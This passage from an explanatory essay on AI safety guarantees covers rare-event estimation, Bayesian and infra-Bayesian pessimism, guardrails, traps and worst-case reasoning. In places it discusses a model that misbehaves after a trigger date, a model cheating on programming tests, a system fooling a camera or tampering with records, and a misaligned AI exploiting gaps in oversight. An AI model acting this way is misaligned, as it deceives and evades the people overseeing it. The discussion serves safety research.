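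Low probability estimation tries to achieve the same goal with far fewer runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the task as estimating how often a model's output has some property on a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to find by random sampling. One hope is to catch models like the one that behaves well until 2032. A tester may be unable to write a document that convinces the model it is 2032. Hilton suggests randomizing the details the tester is unsure of, such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the possible documents would convince it. A good estimator could then detect the small probability of misbehaviour without finding any of those documents.

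Wu and Hilton's experiments were much simpler. They used language models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. Each method had to estimate the probability that a model would rank one particular token as the most likely to come next. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, and they selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, in which the chosen token would usually not appear.

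Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution and corrects for the change. Suppose one input in a million triggers a failure, and a tester can find a distribution in which half of the inputs do. Each trigger is now 500,000 times as likely, so the tester counts it as 1/500,000 of a failure. A thousand samples would contain about 500 triggers, so the estimate would be 500 × (1/500,000) ÷ 1,000, which is the correct one in a million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that made the event more likely. One method adjusted each position in the input separately and worked better on the smaller models. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens, and worked better on the larger models.

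Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on random inputs instead of looking for triggers. It records the activations just before the output and splits each one into a part along a direction that favours a chosen token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent. If large values of one tended to occur with values of the other that cancelled them, the estimate would be too high.

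Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The fourth method, a simple fit of a normal distribution, was barely better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, and sometimes this is infeasible. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input begins with 100 zero bits. Nobody could feasibly find such an input, but because hash outputs look random, anyone who can see this rule in the model can estimate the probability at about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Methods that analyse the model's internals are attractive for this reason, even though their estimates were worse than importance sampling's in the experiments.

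The comparison also made the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They introduced a score that can handle estimates of zero, and a new estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, even though each stage only involved a one-in-ten event.

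When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator beat quadratic logit decomposition on two of the three models in Wu and Hilton's benchmark and roughly tied on the third. Quadratic logit decomposition won when the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it usually overestimates. For catastrophic failures, an estimator that tends to overestimate is probably preferable.

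Angell and colleagues have since extended this work by applying importance sampling to real chat models. They changed a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also builds on it, using such probabilities for a set of test queries to forecast how the worst risk grows with the number of users. It assumes that future queries will resemble past ones.

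The Alignment Research Center's method for networks with random weights avoids sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with the mean and spread of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the weights change these and a few other statistics. For networks with four hidden layers, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its error was under 30 percent for probabilities of around one in 570,000, while an event that rare would probably not appear in that many samples. The researchers don't expect the method to work well on trained networks as it stands.

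None of this is yet a guarantee for a trained model. A guarantee needs an upper bound on the probability of failure, but an estimator that misses a trigger can return zero for a failure that will happen.

### Probable maximum precipitation

Dam engineers have recently had to choose whether to base design standards on physical possibility or on a very small probability. For more than 75 years, US engineers have designed the most hazardous dams and nuclear plants to withstand the "probable maximum precipitation". The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) defined this as, in theory, the greatest depth of rain "physically possible" over a given area and duration.

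The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) recommends abandoning that definition, mainly because nobody has shown that rainfall has an upper limit. The National Academies also found that no theory from first principles supports one. In practice, engineers take the heaviest storms on record, judge which of them could have struck the site, and increase the rainfall to allow for moister air. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on how far engineers think one Pennsylvania storm of 1942, whose peak of 780 millimetres was measured in a mason jar, could have moved. Storms have exceeded some of the official maxima, so those maxima cannot be physical limits.

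The proposed definition is a depth with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period, so someone has to choose the probability. The National Academies roughly estimate that the present figures correspond to annual probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in ten million. At one in 10,000, about two of the country's more than 16,000 high-hazard dams would fail catastrophically each year, even though that probability sounds cautious for a single dam. The report leaves the choice of probability to federal and state agencies because it depends on how much risk society will accept.

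Such probabilities are hard to estimate for the same reason as in AI. Rainfall records cover 10 to 100 years, while the storms in question come once in 10,000 to ten million years. The report therefore proposes simulating large numbers of storms with physics-based climate models, which will take years. *Project Updates* (Mahoney, 2026) described NOAA's modernization as still under way in October 2026, and NOAA's *Learning from the past* describes the estimates in use as decades old.

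Estimates made under the old definition implied an acceptable risk that varied by a factor of a thousand, even though the definition seemed to avoid choosing one. An AI developer who looked at the worst cases on record and claimed to cover "everything physically possible" would likewise be accepting some risk without having chosen how much.

### When the average is as bad as the worst case

There is also a theoretical objection to relying on a prior. One natural choice for someone with little evidence is the universal prior, which favours simplicity. It gives each string x the weight

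m(x) = 2^(−K(x)),

where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. (The weights add up to less than 1, which does no harm here.) A string of a million zeros has a short program and a large weight, while a typical random string of a million bits has a weight of about two to the minus one million.

Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that averaging over this prior makes almost no difference to an algorithm's running time. Take any algorithm that stops on every input. Let T(n) be its longest running time on inputs of n bits, and let A(n) be its average running time on those inputs, weighted by m. Then there is a constant c, the same for every n, such that

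T(n)/c ≤ A(n) ≤ T(n).

The proof relies on one property of the universal prior. Let P be any probability distribution that a program can approximate from below, meaning that the program produces better and better lower estimates of each probability. Then there is a constant c such that

m(x) ≥ P(x)/c for every x.

Roughly, this holds because a program can describe x by first describing P and then using a code in which x takes about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. The description of P has the same length for every x, and that length determines c.

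Now let aₙ be the total weight that m gives to inputs of n bits. Since the algorithm always stops, a program can run it on all 2ⁿ of these inputs and find the slowest, taking the first in alphabetical order if several tie. Call that input xₙ. Define P by moving all of the weight for each length onto the slowest input, so that P(xₙ) = aₙ and every other input of that length has probability zero. A program can approximate aₙ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding the weight of each n-bit string they output. The property above therefore applies to P, and

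m(xₙ) ≥ aₙ/c.

So at every length, the slowest input has at least 1/c of the weight. Even if the algorithm took no time on the other inputs, its average would be at least T(n)/c. The average also can't exceed the maximum, which completes the proof.

*When Average Case is the Worst Case* (Computational Complexity, 2004) explains that a small set of worst-case inputs has a short description, so the universal prior gives it more weight. *Average case, worst case and the universal distribution* (Matos, 2009) gives the example of an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on a few bad inputs of length n and n steps on the rest. If all inputs of the same length are equally likely, the average can be proportional to n only if there are at most roughly n bad inputs of each length. Each bad input can then be described by n and its position in the list of bad inputs, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits. At n = 100,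 the universal prior gives a bad input a weight of about one in 10,000, compared with about 10⁻³⁰ if all inputs are equally likely. The average becomes exponential, at about 2ⁿ/n² steps. For Quicksort, the universal prior raises the average from order n log n to order n².

### Extending the theorem to loss

Li and Vitanyi prove their result for running time and note that it also holds for memory. They don't discuss harm, but the proof carries over if a program can calculate the loss L(w), between 0 and 1, for every case w that a finite string can describe. Replace the slowest input with the case of greatest loss among those of length n. The same steps show that

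worst loss at length n ≤ c × average loss at length n.

A bound of ε on the average would then give a worst-case bound of cε. If the probability of a catastrophe among cases of length n were below 1/c, no case of that length could be catastrophic. An average-case guarantee would therefore be no easier to meet than a worst-case one, apart from the constant c.

This extension is reasonable when a fixed program scores a network's outputs for harm, but it is doubtful for harm in the world, where effects can continue indefinitely and nobody has a program that measures them.

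The constant c is the larger problem. Li and Vitanyi show that it can be exponential in the length of the shortest program for P. To find the worst case, that program generally has to include the algorithm itself, so c is about 2 to the power of the length of the algorithm's description in bits, times a further constant. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can take 16 billion bits to describe, so its average loss would have to be below 2 to the power of minus 16 billion before the theorem implied anything about the worst case. A network that learned entirely by playing against itself might be reproducible from a megabyte of code and a seed, but c would still be about 2 to the power of eight million.

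A particular worst case may be much more likely than 1/c. If the most harmful prompt is a stock phrase that takes 30 bits to describe, its weight is about one in a billion, however large the network. As Li and Vitanyi observe, how close the average comes to the worst case depends on how easy the worst inputs are to describe. The theorem gives no reason to think that a large network's worst inputs are easy to describe without the network.

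Li and Vitanyi argue that the result matters in practice because a random sample from any simple, computable distribution usually has a probability close to the one the universal distribution gives it. That holds for typical samples, but an average can depend on untypical ones. In their own example, all lists are equally likely, which is a simple, computable distribution, yet Quicksort is fast on average because the lists it sorts slowly are so rare. A developer with evidence about inputs can use a prior under which the average case is much better than the worst case.

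The universal prior also weights programs by their length and ignores how long they run. The program in the proof finds the worst input by trying every input, which no physical computer could do for prompts of 1,000 tokens. A realistic prior need not give an input more weight just because such a program would eventually find it.

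## Taking the worst case within a set of plausible hypotheses

A bound that covers every case above a probability threshold uses a prior to select the cases, then limits how bad the worst of them can be. Several researchers have applied the same idea to hypotheses about the world. A developer discards the hypotheses that the evidence makes too unlikely, then acts as if the most dangerous one left were true.

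Suppose an AI system proposes an action, and three hypotheses about the world are still under consideration. Each has a posterior probability, which is its probability after updating the prior on the evidence.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The expected probability of harm is 0.0009 + 0.0045 + 0.009 = 0.0144. The smallest set that holds 95 percent of the posterior contains A and B, and its worst case is 0.05. The worst case over all three hypotheses is 0.9. Whether the developer allows the action depends on both the rule and the tolerance:

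| Rule | Harm estimate | Tolerance of 0.02 | Tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0144 | Allow | Allow |
| Worst case in the 95 percent set | 0.05 | Reject | Allow |
| Worst case overall | 0.9 | Reject | Reject |

Taking the worst case in the 95 percent set can be less cautious than taking the average, although it looks like a compromise here. If the probability of harm under B were 0.002, the worst case in the set would also be 0.002, but the average would be about 0.01, mostly because of C, which the set leaves out. A small change in the required share can also make the estimate jump. In the original example, raising the share from 95 to 99.5 percent brings C into the set and raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.9.

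### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that should avoid disasters its designers can't describe in advance. It starts with a countable class of world-models, each with a positive prior weight. A world-model gives the probability of the next observation and reward for any history and action. At each step, the agent does the following:

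1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones until their total weight exceeds a fixed share β, such as 95 percent.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected future reward among the kept models is highest. Choosing the option with the best worst case is the maximin rule.
4. It either follows that policy or lets a mentor, such as a trusted person, choose the action.

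To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their posterior weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

The safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Let E be any such event that the agent's models have enough computing power to detect. With probability at least

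1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

the agent never causes E for the first time, except perhaps on a step when the mentor chooses the action. Here w is the prior weight of the true environment, and c is the weight of one particular false model divided by w.

The false model makes the same predictions as the true environment until E happens, then predicts a reward of zero forever. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at c until E happens. The weight of the true environment is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so if β is close enough to 1, the kept set always includes the false model. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either picks another action or defers.

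This doesn't require anyone to define harm, but it makes the agent as reluctant to be the first to cure a disease as to be the first to release one. The theorem can also require extreme pessimism. If w is one in 1,000 and c is one in 100, a 99 percent guarantee needs a β of at least 0.9999999. Under a prior that favours simplicity, c shrinks as E gets harder to describe, so an agent with a fixed β reliably respects only fairly simple precedents. Cohen and Hutter point out that w can be much larger if the mentor makes every choice for a long initial period.

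In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. It can also do better, for example when the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. The agent then ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

All this assumes the true environment is in the class. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every environment that a very broad set of programs can describe, much as the universal prior does for strings. However, no computer could run the resulting agent.

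*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the idea to imitation. Suppose one plausible model of a demonstrator gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A pessimistic imitator uses the lower number for each action, 0.7 and 0.1, and asks for help the remaining 20 percent of the time. With high probability, the imitator is never more likely to take an action unaided than the demonstrator is to take that action. The paper proposes penalizing a reinforcement learner for departing from this imitator, and sums up the resulting rule as "Don't do anything I might never do".

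*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* uses an average instead of a worst case, but sets the lowest possible reward so low that even a small chance of it matters. An event that has never happened might bring that reward forever, and this possibility lowers the agent's expected value. When that value falls too low, the agent hands control to a mentor, which happens only a bounded number of times. The agent also lets mentors explore for on the order of T^(2/3) log T of its first T steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 14 percent of the first million steps and 2 percent of the first billion.

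### A guardrail that trusts the most worried theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the worst case to veto actions that another system proposes. If one of several theories of the world is true, the highest probability of harm under any of them is an upper bound on the true probability, even if nobody knows which theory is true. The evidence makes some theories more plausible than others, so a guardrail can ignore the least plausible.

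Their rule ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δp,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest one predicted by any kept theory. This holds for every action at every time.

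The guarantee holds because misleading data have at most a δ chance of ever pushing the true theory's posterior probability below δp. If they don't, that probability stays above α. This is enough for the guardrail to always keep the true theory, because the combined probability in the rule can't exceed 1. The maximum over the kept theories is then at least the true probability of harm.

Suppose hypotheses A, B and C each had a prior probability of one third. For 95 percent confidence, α can be 0.016, which keeps A and B and gives a bound of 0.05. For 98 percent confidence, α must be below 0.0067, which adds C and raises the bound to 0.9. If the tolerance is 0.1, this small increase in confidence changes the decision from allowing the action to rejecting it.

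This theorem allows the data to depend on the system's own past actions. If the data are instead independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule eventually works, which is to use the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. In the example, that theory is C, with a product of 0.009, so the guardrail would reject the action at either tolerance. But Bengio and colleagues don't show how much data this rule needs before it works.

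They tested both rules on a bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown payoffs. This one had ten arms and exploded, ending the episode, if a reward was too high. The agent considered 1,024 theories and made up to 25 choices in each of 10,000 episodes. When α was small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the bandit rarely exploded but the agent earned little. When α was near 1, explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that uses the average probability of harm.

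The theorem gives 95 percent confidence only if α is below about one in 20,000, which is very cautious. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the worst case to the average when the prior is correct, as it was here. Pessimism is easier to justify when the prior might be wrong.

Pessimism could also help with a problem like the SmartVault's. A guardrail learns about harm from records, and while the records are accurate, the theories "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" fit them equally well. A guardrail with a small enough α would probably keep both theories. If tampering with the records is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail could reject the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false records would be evidence for the wrong theory.

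The main practical problems are excessive caution and computational difficulty. Some simple theories might classify harmless actions as harmful without any data ever contradicting them. Finding which hypotheses to keep is also much harder than estimating the posterior, which is already hard.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it, rather than saying nothing, would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. Going from 1 to 2 percent raises the log-odds by 0.70, while going from 50 to 51 percent raises them by only 0.04. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore block the first increase and allow the second, although each adds one percentage point of risk. The posterior can include several interpretations of "harm", so the guardrail can also allow for uncertainty about what people meant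 by the word.

### When every hypothesis is false

Cohen and Hutter's theorem and the bounds of Bengio and colleagues require the true environment to have a positive prior probability, which it probably doesn't have for an agent that a computer can run. Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that an agent can't contain an exact model of something more complex to compute than itself. The real world includes the agent's own hardware and other agents that may be modelling the agent.

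False hypotheses can still be useful. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, an agent that assumes independent flips will settle on a probability of about 50 percent, which is a reasonable approximation. But the same assumption fails badly if the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 flips there have been 21 heads, and the Bayesian estimate for heads, starting from a uniform prior over the coin's bias, is (21 + 1)/(31 + 2) = 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails. At the end of every later run, the agent again gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't come up at all in the next run, so more data never fixes the problem.

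A commenter on Gelb's post objected that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to calculate what that hypothesis predicts. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of n points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are connected to each other, or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the agent can tell them apart by asking about a network in which every point is connected to every other, where the first gives n and the second gives 1. The reply was that such examples are contrived, and that any class of hypotheses that people could write down and an agent could feasibly learn is unlikely to include an exact description of the universe. That seems right for the physical world, but less so for a closed system such as a board game.

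Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem, and set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in 2020. Interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy called the problem non-realizability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set of distributions instead of a single one. The set is closed and also convex, so it includes every weighted average of its members. Given a credal set C, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

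min over P in C of E_P[u(a)],

where u is utility. This is maximin expected utility.

An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions, and a bet pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red. If the credal set contains the probabilities of red from 0.4 to 0.6, the bet's worst-case expected value is $40, and so is that of the same bet on black. With a single probability, the two bets would have to be worth $100 in total. People typically value both bets below bets on an urn known to hold 50 balls of each colour, a pattern called the Ellsberg paradox.

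Gelb gives an example where this caution avoids a loss. Omega, a very good predictor, asks Bob one of two unrelated yes-no questions. Bob can bet on his answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. He thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But if there is a question Bob will get wrong, Omega asks him that one. Bob then wins only if he would have been right on both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. In the worst case she would lose money by betting, so she declines.

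An infra-Bayesian agent can also have an ordinary prior over credal sets. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and credal set Cᵢ, the value of a policy π is

Σᵢ wᵢ × (min over P in Cᵢ of E_P[u(π)]).

Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.8 puts the probability of harm between 0.001 and 0.01, and another with weight 0.2 puts it between 0.02 and 0.1. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages them by weight to get 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.028. Cohen and Hutter's agent would first use the weights to decide which models to keep, then take the worst of those.

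Updating needs some care. If the agent simply applied Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and took the new minimum, it might abandon a plan that it had correctly judged best beforehand. The infra-Bayesian update therefore also keeps track of the payoff expected in situations that didn't arise. Suppose a distribution gave rain a 30 percent chance, and the plan would have earned 10 in the rain. If the day is dry, the agent multiplies that distribution's expected payoff for dry weather by 0.7 and adds 3. (It then rescales the whole set.)

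### Learning with credal sets

Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that an agent can learn which credal sets it faces. In each of N rounds, the agent picks an arm, and an opponent picks any distribution from that arm's credal set to determine the outcome. The agent knows a class of possible hypotheses but not which one is true. Its regret is

N × V − expected total reward,

where V is the best worst-case reward per round available to someone who knows the true hypothesis. For hypotheses with a certain linear structure, the regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows roughly as √N. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

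In an example from Kosoy's 2024 thesis, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one area make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The algorithm learns the total number of trips and assumes the worst about how they divide. This standard of success is weaker, because the regret bound doesn't require the algorithm to take advantage of a convenient division, even if the trips usually divide that way.

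*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended such bounds to some problems in which actions have lasting effects. Neither result shows that a computer could run the algorithm quickly. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gave a fast algorithm for the special case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. Its regret also grows as about √N. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes instead form a simplex, which is the natural way to represent probabilities over a finite list. This is because finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis.

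Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that works on very small problems. In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. Before every choice, an unknown process resets each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1, to between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents had a worse worst case, but only because the researchers gave them priors concentrated on a single corner of the allowed range. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent.

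A more informative experiment has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better, but assumed the worst about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents below always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

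| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, which was 99 times the Bayesian's. The better arm gives 0.4 more reward per pull in a safe world, so this regret is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times.

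The Bayesian agent also needed a very inaccurate prior to fail this badly. Judging from the regret figures, the better arm had about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull in risky worlds. For an agent that gives risky worlds probability q, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10q on average, which is below 0.3 when q is above 4 percent. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds only a 5 percent probability would therefore also have avoided the better arm, once it knew which arm was better.

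### Hypotheses outside the set

Like any guarantee, the ones these methods provide don't apply if the truth lies outside the set of hypotheses. Infra-Bayesians can reply that a credal set is much easier to get right than a full description of the world. It only has to be right about the regularities it specifies, so the traffic algorithm doesn't need a theory of how people choose between the beach and the cinema. The agent is also pessimistic only about what it can't learn.

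This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kosoy and Pathak state that the class must still contain a true hypothesis, even if only a partial one. If a new stadium makes the number of leisure trips rise every month, all the traffic algorithm's hypotheses are false, and its regret bound no longer applies.

A developer could add a credal set that contains every distribution, which is certain to include the truth. But then the stranger's bomb is possible again, and every action has the same worst case. An agent with this credal set may also be unable to learn, as Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*. Suppose its probabilities that a drug is harmful include every number strictly between 0 and 1, and a test gives a result that is 1,000 times as likely if the drug is safe. Bayes' rule lowers each probability, but 0.999999 only falls to 0.999, and probabilities closer to 1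 fall even less. The updated probabilities still fill the whole range, so the agent's worst case hasn't changed. Someone therefore has to decide which regularities to rely on, just as a developer has to decide what to put in T.

### Traps

Even an agent whose hypotheses include the truth may make an irreversible mistake, called a trap, before it finds out which hypothesis is true. Suppose an agent must choose between two identical doors, one leading to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to a room that gives no reward and has no exit. Whichever door the agent picks, there is a possible environment in which it gets no reward. Flipping a coin loses half of the available reward on average. Regret therefore grows in proportion to time, and nothing the agent learns afterwards can help. As Cohen and Hutter note, this is why no useful regret bound can hold in all environments.

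Maximin doesn't solve this either, since both doors have a worst case of zero. Kosoy's bandit problems have no traps because every round offers the same arms, whatever happened before. Even the risky arm in the experiment by Aryal and colleagues wasn't a trap in this sense, because the agent could keep playing after losing 1,000.

The usual solution is to let the agent ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, their algorithm performs almost as well as the mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes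 how to convert an ordinary learning algorithm into one that avoids catastrophe. The agent follows the original algorithm when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. Both papers measure safety by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because small risks add up over a long run.

These guarantees depend heavily on the mentor, though the mentor doesn't have to recognize every danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may be unable to spot a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out by accident. But the agent is only guaranteed to be about as safe as the mentor, so asking for help won't protect it if the mentor doesn't know which door is the trap either.

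## Whether something is searching for the bad cases

Two people can agree on how rare a failure is and still disagree about whether a guarantee has to cover it, often because only one of them expects something to search for the failure.

Suppose one in a million of the actions open to an AI system would be disastrous. A single action drawn at random is then disastrous with probability 10⁻⁶. Now suppose a hostile system examines ten million independently drawn actions and takes a disastrous one if it finds any. It finds at least one with probability

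1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

Disastrous actions are equally rare in both cases, but their rarity gives almost no protection against the hostile system.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, separates several reasons for assuming that things will go as badly as they could, and thinks alignment researchers often conflate them. Each reason calls for a different reply to someone who says a failure is far-fetched. Each also seems to support a different admissible set, though Shlegeris doesn't discuss admissible sets.

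| Reason | Reply to "that's far-fetched" | What a guarantee should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against the developer | It's a strange action, but the opponent is looking for strange actions | Whatever physics and the opponent's resources let it find and do |
| Most of the available options are bad | It's actually likely, so let's discuss the distribution | Whatever the regularities of learning or a realistic prior make likely enough |
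| A general solution is better | Perhaps, but a solution to this case will also work in easier ones | The widest set for which the problem can still be solved |
| Effort should go where it matters most | Perhaps, but work on this case makes the most difference | Nothing in particular |

Shlegeris adds that many unlikely failures can be worth preventing together, and that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

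Mary Phuong suggested to Shlegeris that when to believe things will go badly is a separate question from when to work on the possibility that they will. Only the first bears directly on what a guarantee has to cover. The inventors of public-key cryptography, for example, assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They didn't think this was usually true, but the assumption was simple, and a method that is secure under it also works when nobody is listening. ARC's physical rule has a similar justification, which fails if the assumption makes the problem unsolvable.

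The argument about effort doesn't always favour working on bad cases. Suppose the chance of success p is a logistic function of how far alignment progress exceeds the difficulty of the problem. A small amount of progress then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent, so the same work raises p about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at either extreme. Someone who thinks success is likely should therefore work on worlds that are worse than they expect, while someone who thinks failure is likely should work on worlds that are better than they expect.

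### A misaligned AI and gradient descent

Shlegeris's main example of confusing these reasons is treating the training process as an opponent. Unlike a misaligned AI, gradient descent doesn't look for gaps in the developer's oversight.

Suppose training can go wrong in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in 100,000. The total risk is about 1 percent, and ruling out 900 of them lowers it to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose a misaligned AI knows of 1,000 gaps in its developer's oversight, and the developer closes 900. The AI can still use any of the other 100, so the risk has hardly changed.

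For training, then, the risk depends on how common bad models are, not on whether any exist. Shlegeris notes that if half the models training might find were aligned, there would be a 50 percent chance of getting an aligned one. The counting arguments for deceptive models rely on the same reasoning, since their premise is that most of the available models are bad, not that training searches for the worst ones.

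Gradient descent does search for low loss or high reward, though. Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, shows how much this can matter even when nothing is hostile. If we draw ten numbers at random between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1. With a million draws, it is almost certainly near 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If we measure distance from 0.501 instead, it is almost certainly near 0. A tiny error in the objective can therefore reverse the result of a strong search.

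Garrabrant's claim that any optimization at all drastically changes small probabilities seems a little too strong. If one in a million actions is disastrous, and a system picks the highest-scoring of ten million actions using scores unrelated to harm, its choice still has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous. Optimization raises that chance when harmful actions score well. That is why the SmartVault's search can settle on plans that fool the camera, and why Anthropic's model learned to cheat on programming tests.

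Some people would call training adversarial in a broader sense. *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* gives the example of a developer who deletes something dangerous from the training data but leaves a gap with a recognizable shape. A capable enough learner could infer what was missing, so the developer would prefer a less capable one. The post treats that preference as the sign of an adversarial situation. The risk that a learner will fill in the gap is a good reason to retest as models improve. But such a learner isn't searching the developer's mistakes for the most harmful one, so fixing most of the mistakes still removes most of the risk.

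The same question lies behind an older dispute about fixing objectives after deployment. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that competent developers could add terms to an AI's objective when it misbehaved in unforeseen ways. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* objects that this assumes no powerful adversarial pressure will exploit the flaws. LeCun's approach is reasonable if failures happen by chance and the early ones are small. It is much less safe if a capable system is choosing which flaw to exploit and when, because the first failure anyone notices may be disastrous.

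### What a searcher can reach

A search makes rare cases matter only if the searcher can reach them and recognize them. Suppose each option is disastrous with probability p, and the searcher recognizes a disastrous option with probability r. If it examines n independent options, it succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ.

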